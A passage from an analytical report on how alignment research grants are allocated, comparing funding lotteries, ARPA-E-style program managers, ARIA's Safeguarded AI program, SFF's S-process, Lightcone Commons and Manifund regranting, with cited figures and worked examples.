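Holding the draw early probably saves the most work. Luebber and colleagues estimate that Freiraum's 2024 round, which had a budget of €50 million, cost applicants, reviewers and staff €4.19 million in working time. That is 68% less than the €13.13 million they estimate it would have cost if everyone who wanted to apply had submitted a full proposal.

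The larger figure is for a hypothetical competition and depends on what applicants said they would have done. Fewer than a fifth of those invited answered the surveys on applicants' time. Teaching grants are also rare in Germany, so an ordinary competition might have attracted unusually many proposals. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending almost 11 hours on each short outline, or about 65,000 hours for all 6,033, twice the total for the full proposals.

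A draw at the end doesn't reduce how much applicants have to write. It can shorten panel meetings, because members no longer have to argue about which of two very similar proposals is better. But if the lottery attracts more applicants, there are more applications to check against the threshold. The British Academy reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100, and it has published no figures on reviewers' total hours. Leeds used 14 reviewers instead of 20, and all of them finished, whereas 15 reviews were missing the year before. However, it had also replaced ten scored criteria with six yes-or-no questions and used two reviewers per application instead of three, so the draw itself may have saved little work.

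### Do applicants and reviewers accept it?

People seem to accept funding lotteries more once they have experienced one. Some of Volkswagen's jurors had reservations at first, but according to DORA all of them eventually favored the process, and the foundation received no complaints from applicants. EMBO, an organization of European life scientists, reports that Swiss panel members had mixed reactions but became more accepting over time. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that, according to the British Academy's chief executive, an unexpected benefit was that rejected applicants were more accepting of the outcome. Applicants may find it easier to lose a draw than to be told their idea was not good enough.

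Surveys of winners are less informative. Of the Volkswagen grantees who responded, 92% valued the procedure for promoting equal opportunity, but all of them had received money. Freiraum's survey was more balanced because it came before the draw. About 50% of applicants preferred the lottery and 48% preferred ordinary review. Applicants liked the reduced workload, but only 35% thought the lottery was fairer, and only 25% expected it to fund better projects.

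Some researchers who study peer review object to lotteries on principle. At a 2022 Volkswagen Foundation conference, they argued that scientific quality must always decide and that a draw risks making funding arbitrary. Supporters reply that funding is already partly arbitrary, and the studies of reviewer agreement support them. That justifies a draw among proposals that reviewers can't tell apart, but it doesn't justify giving A and C the same chance.

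Davies and Ingram ask whether a draw merely moves bias to when reviewers set the threshold. One of their reviewers gave some support to this worry, remarking that each application they passed reduced the chances of the others. A reviewer with a favorite could improve its odds in the draw by failing its competitors. Three of the 12 applicants who answered the Leeds questionnaire said the element of chance had put them off, though seven said it made no difference.

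Winners might also worry that colleagues will think less of a grant won by luck. Most Volkswagen grantees saw no such stigma, but Dagmar Simon, who evaluated the program, thinks the foundation's high reputation protected them and that grantees of a less well-known funder might have faced more. Casadevall and Fang (2016) observe in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”* that lotteries also face a political barrier, because government agencies are reluctant to admit that peer review can't reliably rank applications.

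### What happened to the research

Researchers can use funding lotteries to study two questions about research quality. They can test whether a grant helped applicants by comparing those who won the draw with those who lost, and whether a draw picks worse projects than a panel by comparing the projects chosen each way. The best randomized evidence covers only the effect of a grant.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants for its Explorer grants in 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 winners and losers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39. Their citations were 1.06 times as high (0.79 to 1.43).

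These results are compatible with the grant reducing a researcher's publications by a third or increasing them by almost 40%, so they don't show that funding is useless. HERC, the Oxford health economics center involved in the study, calls it inconclusive but important as a proof of concept. The sample grew slowly because New Zealand's draw had decided only three to eleven grants a year, as the Volkswagen Foundation noted while its own trial was under way. Some applicants who lost the draw may also have found money elsewhere, which would make the groups more alike.

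The Volkswagen program compared projects chosen by a jury with projects chosen by a draw. In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications, and the numbers of patents and articles didn't differ. The foundation concluded that greater diversity had not reduced quality. But the whole program made only 183 grants, some of them before the draw was introduced. If each group had 60 projects, for example, the margin of error for the difference in publication rates would be about 18 percentage points. The draw also included the jury's own picks, so the groups may have overlapped. Equal publication rates also don't show whether either group produced an exceptional result, which was the aim of the program.

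The most detailed evaluation concerns 1000 Ideas, a program that the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) has run since 2019. It gives grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Its board screens anonymous applications, an international jury identifies the fundable ones, and FWF can then choose among them by lottery. FWF commissioned *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which found that after winning a grant, researchers combined fields in more novel ways than unsuccessful applicants did. Citations varied more than for FWF's ordinary projects, as one would expect if the program had backed riskier work. Between a fifth and a quarter of grantees said their original plan had failed, though many still learned something useful.

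Vingre argues in *Funding high-risk research* that the lottery changed what FWF funded, because applicants' earlier citations predicted success less well under the draw and signs of novelty predicted it better. A draw ignores both citations and novelty, so it can easily weaken the link with citations, but any preference for novel applicants must come from the screening stages or from chance. Anonymous review, small grants and the program's open tolerance of failure could all have contributed to the other results, and the evaluation can't fully separate their effects from the lottery's.

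Vingre and colleagues also report that 1000 Ideas projects attracted €47.5 million in later funding, about three times the €16.3 million FWF had spent on them. This shows that the projects remained competitive, but some of these researchers would have won other grants anyway, so we can't tell from the ratio how much of the later funding resulted from the program.

### Why a decisive trial is so expensive

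Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, worked out what a proper test would require. A funder would assign fundable applications at random to either a lottery or a normal panel and compare the results. The number of funded projects needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

Here d is the difference the funder wants to detect, in standard deviations. The two numbers in parentheses come from the usual 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference.

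Stafford and colleagues chose a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which they regard as moderate. Detecting it would take 132 funded projects in each group, or 1,320 applications in total if a fifth are funded. A large British medical funder that could supply 180 suitable applications a year would take 7.3 years just to make the grants. The researchers would then need time to do the work, and the health service to adopt it, so the first full results might arrive after about 17 years. The trial could cost around £1 million, excluding the grants, which the funder would have made anyway.

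Detecting a difference half as large (d = 0.2) would take four times as many projects, which the same funder would need 29 years to fund. The 15% difference in citations that Li and Agha associated with a clearly worse review score was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so detecting it would take more than 3,000 funded projects in each group. No alignment funder could run a trial that large, and results from a field as different as medicine might not apply to alignment anyway.

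Funders can answer easier questions much faster. Stafford and colleagues suggest "shadow experiments", in which a panel makes the real decisions while analysts simulate a lottery on the same applications. This would show how a lottery might change the mix of winners. It wouldn't show how the rejected projects would have turned out, or whether a real lottery would attract different applicants.

### Would a draw suit alignment grants?

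No alignment funder is known to have awarded grants by lot, though one could have settled a close decision with a coin toss without announcing it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses software to combine its evaluators' valuations, and its funders can make final adjustments. Donor lotteries, which some effective altruists use, randomly select the donor who will decide where pooled money goes, so no grant depends directly on the draw.

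Small first grants are the best candidates for a draw, because reviewers know little about the applicants, a mistake costs little, and a week of investigation could cost a large fraction of the grant. *The grant decision boundary* gives lightly fictionalized examples of applications narrowly accepted or rejected by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individual researchers. One example is a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research that included work on detecting deception. EA Funds is now closing that fund and replacing it with one that plans to make fast, early-stage grants and tolerate failure, which would suit a draw well. The British government's Alignment Project could also use a draw for its last few places. AISI announced the project's first 60 grants from an open call, which already gives reviewers a pool of proposals to compare.

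A draw among proposals that pass a review threshold won't help an agenda that most reviewers think worthless, because its proposals won't enter the draw. In Avin's simulations, lotteries did well by funding projects that reviewers couldn't judge, but nearly all the real lotteries described here first remove proposals that reviewers dislike. An alignment funder that wanted the same benefit could let any one qualified reviewer admit a proposal to the draw, provided nobody had raised a serious concern about harm. Nobody has tested this weaker and cheaper kind of golden ticket.

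Lotteries are a poor fit for very large grants. Spending an extra $50,000 to investigate a $10 million request adds 0.5% to its cost and might reveal a good reason to refuse it. An established organization also has staff to pay and can't plan well if its budget depends on a draw each year. Even the FWF, which is keeping the lottery as an option in 1000 Ideas, says that randomization has limits in large, long-term programs. The trials provide no evidence that lotteries work at this scale, since most involved grants between £10,000 and €175,000, and even Freiraum's were at most €400,000.

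Projects that might make AI systems more dangerous are unsuitable for a lottery for another reason. A draw treats all its entries as about equally worth funding, but such a project could do far more harm than an ordinary failure. Someone should investigate that risk before the draw, and reviewers who disagree about it shouldn't leave the answer to chance.

For small grants, a draw would also help alignment funders learn whether their money makes a difference. Suppose 60% of funded applicants were still working on alignment two years later, compared with 40% of those who lost the draw. Detecting that difference would take about 126 people in each group by the statistical standards Stafford and colleagues used, and a busy fund might reach that number within a few years. Applicants who lost could still seek money elsewhere, so the comparison would measure the value of that fund's grants rather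 than of funding in general.

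## How program managers choose, and with what results

A program manager personally decides whether to fund a proposal that reviewers disagree about, rather than leaving the decision to a lottery, and then supervises the work. The best-known example is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which hires scientists and engineers as program managers for a few years each and lets them choose what to fund. These managers can ask outside experts for advice but don't have to take it. Regrantors and foundation staff often choose just as freely, but they don't usually supervise the research.

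Supporters of the model often mention that research DARPA funded in the 1950s and 1960s led to the internet and GPS. Two successes that large could make up for many failures, but we can't tell from them whether another way of choosing projects would have done worse. Better data come from ARPA-E, which Congress set up to use DARPA's methods in energy research.

### How the model works

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes the process at ARPA-E. The agency hires a technical expert as a program manager, usually for three years, to design a program around a specific target. One early program sought electric car batteries that would cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when typical systems cost $800 to $1,200. Applicants send short concept papers, and the agency encourages some of them to write full proposals. Outside experts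 score the full proposals, and applicants can reply to the criticisms. The manager then recommends which to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

The manager negotiates milestones and a budget with each team and can change them later. On average, these changes lengthened projects from 2.2 years to 2.7 and raised their budgets from $2.1 million to $2.4 million. Managers soon leave the agency, so they have no career there to protect by making safe choices.

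Under this model, an agency deals with expert disagreement by acting on one informed view at a time. In the earlier example of three experts who believe in different worlds, a manager who shared the first expert's view would fund proposal A and two of the safe projects. Proposals B and C would wait for later managers who believed in them, and with three-year terms the last could wait six years. The agency can shorten the wait by running several programs at once, but this adds variety only if it hires managers who disagree.

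A manager can still fund a variety of approaches within a program. The battery program funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that used no lithium. ARPA-E encourages this variety so that at least one project is likely to reach the target. An outside reviewer typically saw only about six proposals and couldn't judge how well each would complement the rest.

### How often managers overruled reviewers

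Goldstein and Kearney obtained the scores for 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. On average, three reviewers rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. The agency selected 31%.

To see what ordinary peer review might have chosen, they ranked each program's proposals by average score and marked as many from the top as the manager had selected. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, which had received $393 million in all, 55% had scored too low to be marked. That figure would have been about 69% if managers had ignored the scores, so managers took some account of reviewers but often overruled them. Ranking proposals by their lowest or highest score gave similar results, and 28% of the projects would have been rejected under all three rankings.

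Managers also seemed to prefer proposals that divided reviewers. Among proposals with the same average score, those whose scores had a standard deviation one point higher were 14 percentage points more likely to be selected. But the standard deviation typically differed by only about half a point between proposals, which corresponds to a difference of about 6 percentage points in the chance of selection. The result was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews.

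The evidence is firmer that managers wanted a proposal to have at least one champion. An extra point from the most favorable reviewer raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points when the lowest score stayed the same. An extra point from the harshest reviewer raised it by only 3, an effect that could easily be due to chance. ARPA-E's managers behaved somewhat like panel members with unlimited golden tickets, except that they also tended to agree with the majority of reviewers.

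Scores for technical merit and impact predicted selection, while scores for qualifications and management hardly did. Medical reviewers, by contrast, agreed most about the investigator. A manager who cares mainly about the idea may give newcomers a better chance than a panel that relies on track records.

Goldstein and Kearney also counted uses of fifteen words in the reviewers' comments. "Creative" was the only one that clearly predicted selection after they accounted for the average score, and "novel" made no difference. With fifteen words tested, the chance of at least one result this strong by luck was roughly one in ten, so the finding needs to be replicated.

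None of these patterns shows why a manager chose a project. Several managers said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments. Some gave less weight to reviewers from outside the project's field. Managers also saw the applicants' replies, which the data don't include.

### Did overruling reviewers make results worse?

The table compares projects that scored below the line with those above it, after adjusting for the program, the initial budget and the type of organization. "Market engagement" includes private investment, a new company or a commercial product. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

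| Result | Share of all projects | Difference for projects below the line | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −6 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 points | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3 points | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4 points | −10 to +18 |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the managers' choices did not significantly reduce short-term performance. That is a fair description, but the intervals are wide enough to include a substantial loss or gain. One warning sign was that projects that fell below the line because of their lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. One such result in fifteen comparisons could be chance, but it could also mean that some of the harsh reviewers had noticed real problems.

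Even exactly equal results could have two explanations. The managers might have recognized good projects that reviewers missed, or the scores might have contained so little information that a lottery would have done equally well. To tell which, we would need to know how the high-scoring proposals that managers passed over would have turned out. Wang makes the related criticism that the study doesn't compare managers' choices with the choices they would have made by following another named rule on the same budget.

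The period was also very short for energy research. The oldest projects had begun six years before the data ended, and transforming the energy system, which is the agency's goal, could take decades. If the managers' riskier choices eventually produce one enormous success, an average over the first few years won't show it. Goldstein and Kearney cite other studies in which ARPA-E projects produced more patents and publications than other energy department research, but those studies compare whole agencies, which differ in much more than who picks the projects. Kearney also disclosed that he invests with a venture firm that supports some companies ARPA-E has funded.

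### Small grants from program officers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives its program officers a narrower version of this power. They can award small grants for urgent or early-stage research without outside review. IFP, an American think tank that favors giving officers more discretion, says NSF has used these grants effectively and used them to respond to COVID-19 faster than the National Institutes of Health did.

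Speed can matter a great deal in alignment because a project on a new model may be out of date by the time a panel meets. But a faster response doesn't show that the officers chose better projects than reviewers would have. As with lotteries, the case for letting officers decide is strongest for small grants, where a mistake costs little, and weaker for an ARPA-style manager, who may control tens of millions of dollars.

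### One manager's alignment agenda

The clearest alignment example is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The agency hired David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, who had spent years developing a plan to guarantee mathematically that AI systems behave safely. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* (simeon c, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, said Dalrymple would grant between £10 million and £50 million for work on his own research agenda.

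Dalrymple originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would limit the risks from other AI systems. Suppose a company wants an AI system to help run a power grid. People would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. An AI would then have to produce a control program and a proof that the program meets the specification in the model. A small, trusted piece of software would check the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

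In a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, ARIA argued that existing safety techniques had serious limitations. It said researchers had put very little effort into quantitative guarantees because people considered them "impossible or impractical". A supporter of the program manager model would see this as an ideal case, since a panel of people with that opinion would probably have rejected the proposals. A skeptic would answer that the opinion may have been right.

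The program originally had three parts. The first would create the mathematical languages, software and tools for people to work with them. The second would train AI systems to use these tools, and the third would try the results in areas such as energy and clinical trials. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice for the first call, gave an estimate of 10 to 16 theory awards, with up to £3.5 million for the first year. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22. Most are in category theory (the mathematics of how structures fit together), probability or formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification). One exception is Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic work, which is closer to agent foundations.

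The program allowed some variety, but only within Dalrymple's thesis. ARPA-E managers could fund a proposal that reviewers disliked, whereas an excellent interpretability proposal would have been outside the scope of Safeguarded AI, however much reviewers liked it. ARIA's most important funding decision was therefore probably to appoint Dalrymple, which it did before any proposals arrived.

### Changes of direction

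Dalrymple changed the plan early on. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the program decided in response to public feedback to bring in people from the application areas sooner, so that they could influence the requirements. ARIA also set aside £18 million for the machine learning part, to go to a single nonprofit organization, and offered up to five teams funding to prepare full proposals over three and a half months.

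In late 2025, shortly before the final applications were due, ARIA canceled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon be able to do much of what the £18 million was meant to achieve. He told ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team, and the officer asked why they didn't stop. Dalrymple hadn't realized this was an option, but he agreed to it, and so did the chief executive.

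A standing grant panel would probably not have canceled nearly a third of a program's budget that quickly. The decision also looks sensible. A later ARIA document cites a benchmark in which ordinary models, given only a specification, wrote verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, though only 27% in another. Models have improved since. But the decision rested on a few people's forecast, and the teams preparing applications had little protection if that forecast was wrong.

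In 2026 ARIA also canceled the planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA considered disproved. ARIA let existing projects finish and moved the program's main applications to cybersecurity, where Dalrymple expected faster feedback and more urgent need.

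By May 2026, Dalrymple had become an adviser, and Nora Ammann was the program's director. In the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the £18 million went to a more ambitious set of tools. She adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time, so the program will concentrate on making society more resilient.

This turnover didn't bring in a rival view. Ammann had worked on the program since before it began and, by ARIA's account, had effectively been running it alongside Dalrymple. Her appointment kept the program's knowledge and relationships, but the program-manager model relies on new managers for variety, and an agency gets less of it by promoting from within the same team.

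### The cybersecurity program and its results so far

*Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for the new cybersecurity work, offers £20 million. ARIA plans to pay three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build important software, such as parts of an operating system, with machine-checked proofs of its security. A separate team will try to break the software.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify for six weeks, the attackers get one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target, which ARIA's program staff must approve. Outside and internal experts advise on applications, but the manager chooses a portfolio of projects. ARIA requires managers to justify their choices internally and to stay out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest.

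This close supervision suits a field where failure is visible within weeks. Few alignment agendas provide feedback that quickly. A manager of theoretical research would have to rely much more on personal judgment when deciding whether a project had missed a milestone or just needed more time.

So far, the program has published little evidence about whether its main idea works. One team, led by the startup HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models and identified possible uses. In December 2026, ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to announce the first successful cybersecurity teams in the coming months. The program is due to end in late 2027 under Ammann's thesis, so the attackers' first reports may be the earliest direct test of its new direction.

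Supporters can reasonably say that the program has already built up a neglected field, and that verified software would be useful even if the gatekeeper never works. DARPA showed earlier that such software could withstand determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. The obstacle has been the labor required. Verifying one small operating system core of 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, and AI could greatly reduce that.

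The main technical objection is that a proof covers only the model of the system and the specification. If people describe the system wrongly or forget a danger, a correct proof can give false confidence. Ammann agrees that this is a serious difficulty, writing in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Describing what a program should do with incoming data is already difficult, and describing everything that could go wrong when an advanced AI acts in the world would be much harder.

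It is also unclear how much of this is still alignment research. Verified software could help contain a misaligned system, but it doesn't give the system the right goals. Ammann's thesis lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, the program could lose much of the help it expects from AI agents. The change might disappoint someone who gave ARIA money in 2024 specifically to solve alignment, but it would please someone who wanted the manager to respond to events.

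ARIA can't tell from this program alone whether Dalrymple and Ammann chose well. In *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, Buck (2022) warned that new agencies could spend five or ten years without learning whether they had made a difference, and urged them to build in variation from the start. For example, ARIA could give equal budgets to two managers with opposing views of alignment and have the same outside experts judge their results. It would be cheaper to keep reviewers' ratings of every proposal, including rejected ones, so that researchers could later repeat Goldstein and Kearney's analysis on alignment grants.

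## How donor-driven alignment funding has worked

Donors can divide their money among evaluators who disagree, without deciding which of them is right, rather than rely on one program manager's view of a field. Jaan Tallinn has done this for years through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), using the S-process, and in 2026 a platform called Lightcone Commons opened a similar process to other donors. Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund use simpler methods.

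### From opinions to grants

In the S-process, each evaluator reads applications and draws a curve for every applicant they might support, showing the value of one more dollar at each level of funding. The curve usually slopes downward, since the first $50,000 might keep a researcher from quitting while the dollar after $500,000 adds little. SFF has the evaluators vote on which topics to discuss, and they revise their curves until the last meeting ends. The donor then draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator, showing the value of giving that evaluator another dollar to allocate.

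Software combines all the curves. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has evaluated for SFF four times, compares the calculation to evaluators taking turns. On each turn, an evaluator gives to the applicant for whom they value another dollar most, taking into account what the others have already funded.

Suppose a donor assigns $200,000 to each of two evaluators, Ann and Ben. Ann wants to fund project P up to $200,000 and then project R. Ben wants to fund Q up to $100,000, then P up to $200,000, and then S. They spend at the same speed. While Ben gives Q its $100,000, Ann gives P $100,000. They then give P $50,000 each, which brings it to $200,000. Ann spends her remaining $50,000 on R, and Ben spends his on S.

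| Evaluator | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $150,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Ben | $50,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

Without Ann, Ben would have given P $100,000. His opinion of P is the same either way, so the amount an evaluator gives is a poor guide to what they think of a project.

In the S-process (the S stands for simulation), donors decide how much to give after seeing which grants their money would fund. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the software and now runs Lightcone Commons, explains why this matters in Austin Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Every evaluator ranks more projects than they expect to fund, so the software can simulate what another million dollars would buy. The donor can look at the resulting grants and the reasoning behind them, then commit the million, commit less, or withdraw. Someone who endows a foundation has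 to trust its staff long before seeing any grants.

### Splitting the bill

Lightcone Commons also has to divide costs between donors who like the same project. Under the rule in Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), these donors share the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount they all support. Anyone who wants to give more pays the rest.

For example, two donors might have budgets of $3 million and $1 million. The larger donor supports a project up to $100,000, and the smaller one up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total.

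This rule gives the larger donor a reason to hide their interest. If they pretended not to like the project, and the smaller donor ranked it high enough, the smaller donor would pay the whole $150,000 and the project would receive the same amount. Being honest costs the larger donor $75,000, which the smaller donor can then spend on their next choice. Evaluators have the same incentive to rank a popular organization low and let someone else pay for it.

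Manifund calls the general problem "funder chicken", in which each donor waits for the others to go first. Habryka answers that donors go last and can check whether an evaluator is gaming the system. Mowshowitz agrees that such gaming would be obvious. That seems plausible for a dozen evaluators who know one another's views, but gaming could get harder to police as the platform grows.

Donors pay a fee of 5%, of which 2% goes to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. Habryka estimates that a round takes a donor two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they trust, about ten if they have to get to know the evaluators, and about fifty if they want to choose projects directly.

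### Disagreement in the 2025 grants

SFF publishes how much each group of evaluators recommended for each organization, which makes it an unusually good source on disagreement among alignment funders. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators worked that year, six in the Main track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness tracks. SFF also simulated a thirteenth evaluator by averaging everyone's curves equally. The table shows some of the results, in thousands of dollars. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

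| Organization | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Timaeus | 80 | 195 | 0 | 1 | 276 |

MIRI, one of the oldest alignment organizations, got 97% of its money from the three people on the Freedom track. It got nothing under the simulated average. If SFF had funded only the average evaluator's choices, MIRI might have done very badly.

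But the zero doesn't prove that most evaluators thought poorly of MIRI. As with Ben and project P, the Freedom track may have filled the need before the average evaluator's turn came. The Main figure may also be low because two of the six people on that track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, work for MIRI. If they stayed out of the decision, only four people could have supported MIRI.

FAR AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, shows the reverse pattern. The Main and Freedom tracks gave it only $73,000 between them, while the average evaluator gave it $676,000. Several evaluators probably liked FAR AI well enough but wanted to fund other organizations first. That would make it similar to the safe projects that all three valued somewhat but none valued most in the example of three experts who believe in different worlds.

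Of the 88 recommendations, 33 drew money from only one of the three tracks, 46 from two, and 9 from all three. The average evaluator supported 31. These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because earlier tracks have already met some needs by the time a later track allocates its money. SFF had also given two of the tracks different aims, though evaluators often crossed between them. The curves would be a much better measure, since they record what evaluators thought before taking anyone else's funding into account. SFF allows evaluators to share their own curves.

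The amounts also depend on matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to add money when other donors give. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million took this form, including $1.39 million of MIRI's total. MIRI had to raise an equal sum by the end of 2025 to collect it all. FAR AI chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it needed to raise about $2.9 million to collect its $719,000. SFF's software gave a higher valuation to applicants who accepted matching pledges, so a large amount may partly reflect the terms an applicant agreed to.

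The S-process funds minority opinions only if the donor wants to fund them, and Tallinn's trust in particular evaluators had a large effect on the outcome. The Freedom and Fairness tracks each had three evaluators, and SFF had expected each track to direct $2 million to $4 million. The Freedom track directed $14 million and the Fairness track $1.8 million.

### Who can block a grant

SFF designed the S-process to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. An evaluator who objects can publicly disendorse a recommendation but can't veto it. At least two evaluators disendorsed the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a company that was still due to receive $667,000. Wang's study gives some reason to distrust lone enthusiasts, but evaluators in the S-process at least have to ration their support.

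The people who run the process have more power to block grants than the evaluators do. In 2026, SFF stopped its fast-track grantors from supporting advocacy organizations. Habryka said about 25 organizations had expected this money, and guessed that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million. The decision was one of his main reasons for starting a separate platform.

Donors and evaluators on Lightcone Commons can't block one another's grants, which protects unpopular research from its critics but also leaves the platform open to the unilateralist's curse. Its staff can refuse to process a grant through their own nonprofit or company, in which case the donor has to send the money another way. Evaluators can read one another's objections before the donor decides, which should help when someone has overlooked a risk but won't stop a donor who has heard the objection and disagrees.

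### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

Evaluators in the S-process have a heavy workload. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), written by one of that year's evaluators, describes a task in which each evaluator had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and rate their interest in every one, or about 20 seconds per application. SFF had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work in total, but this evaluator found that the required tasks alone took much longer. The applications were so long that the evaluator thinks they read none in full, and many of their colleagues relied on AI summaries.

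The organizers replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals and could divide up the deeper investigations. Even an evaluator who spent all 30 hours on those 50 would have only 36 minutes for each, including meetings. Mowshowitz has a higher opinion of SFF but thinks the specific criticisms are valid. Although he had evaluated many of the applicants in earlier years and sometimes spent several times the planned hours, he still felt short of time.

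Evaluators can also misunderstand their own curves. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes an experienced evaluator whose curves implied that no applicant could do anything useful with more than $1.7 million. The evaluator changed some of them after the post's writer objected. Someone who thinks they may be that evaluator replied that the original choice made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

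Mistakes like these matter more in the S-process than on a panel, where averaging would dilute them. The S-process gives each evaluator a budget to preserve their lasting views, but this also preserves their errors. The simulated average evaluator partly corrects for this, but it accounted for only $3.6 million of the funding in 2025, about a tenth of the total. Discussion can catch some of the remaining errors if evaluators have time for it. Baig and colleagues' reviewers sometimes misread even short proposals, so a rushed evaluator with a long application could easily do worse.

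In 2026, SFF applicants also waited five months between the application deadline and the decisions. A faster track partly makes up for this, and its grantors approved over $8 million that April and May. When evaluators later support the same organization, SFF subtracts the early grant from their recommendation. In 2025, only 7 of the 88 listed recommendations were smaller than the early grant, which suggests that the fast grantors seldom gave more than the evaluators would have. However, the list would not include applicants that got an early grant but no recommendation.

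Lightcone Commons tries to fix several of these problems. It plans a round every three months, asks applicants four main questions, and lets evaluators ignore subjects they know little about. Mowshowitz plans to consider only his main interests. Specialization gives him more time per application, but interpretability proposals could end up being judged mostly by people who already believe in interpretability.

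### Regranting at Manifund

Regranting gives individuals budgets to make grants from, without using curves or software. Manifund started its program in 2023 by giving 14 regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. An anonymous donor contributed $1.5 million. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Several regrantors can contribute to the same project.

In its appeal for the next round, Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed, while a professional who has funded the best ones they know must move on to weaker ones. This is a sensible argument for adding a few regrantors to a field where one foundation dominates. It becomes weaker as regrantors' budgets grow, because they also run out of good opportunities that others have missed.

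The first funding for Timaeus is a good example. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Richardson (2025) explains in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that the main supporter, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland. Hubinger therefore knew things about Hoogland that an application could not have shown. The project grew into an organization that has produced many papers, and Hoogland says the money let his team start months earlier.

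### Did one grant pay for the whole program?

Manifund makes a much stronger claim about this grant. In June 2026, Timaeus joined a new organization called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it were a startup and the regrantors as its first investors. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the new money and compares that with everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

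$160 million × 20% = $32 million

$32 million / $599,700 = 53

$143,000 × 53 = $7.6 million

Manifund had spent $5.2 million on regranting by then, so it concludes that this one grant would more than pay back the entire program.

The 20% is a guess, which Manifund presents as cautious because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If the share were below about 14%, the grant would be worth less than $5.2 million. The calculation also leaves out dilution, which shrinks early investors' stakes when a startup sells new shares. Manifund assumes that each year's funding bought the same fraction of Timaeus. If that fraction was 20%, for example, three more years of fundraising would leave the first investors with about half their original stake, worth $3.9 million.

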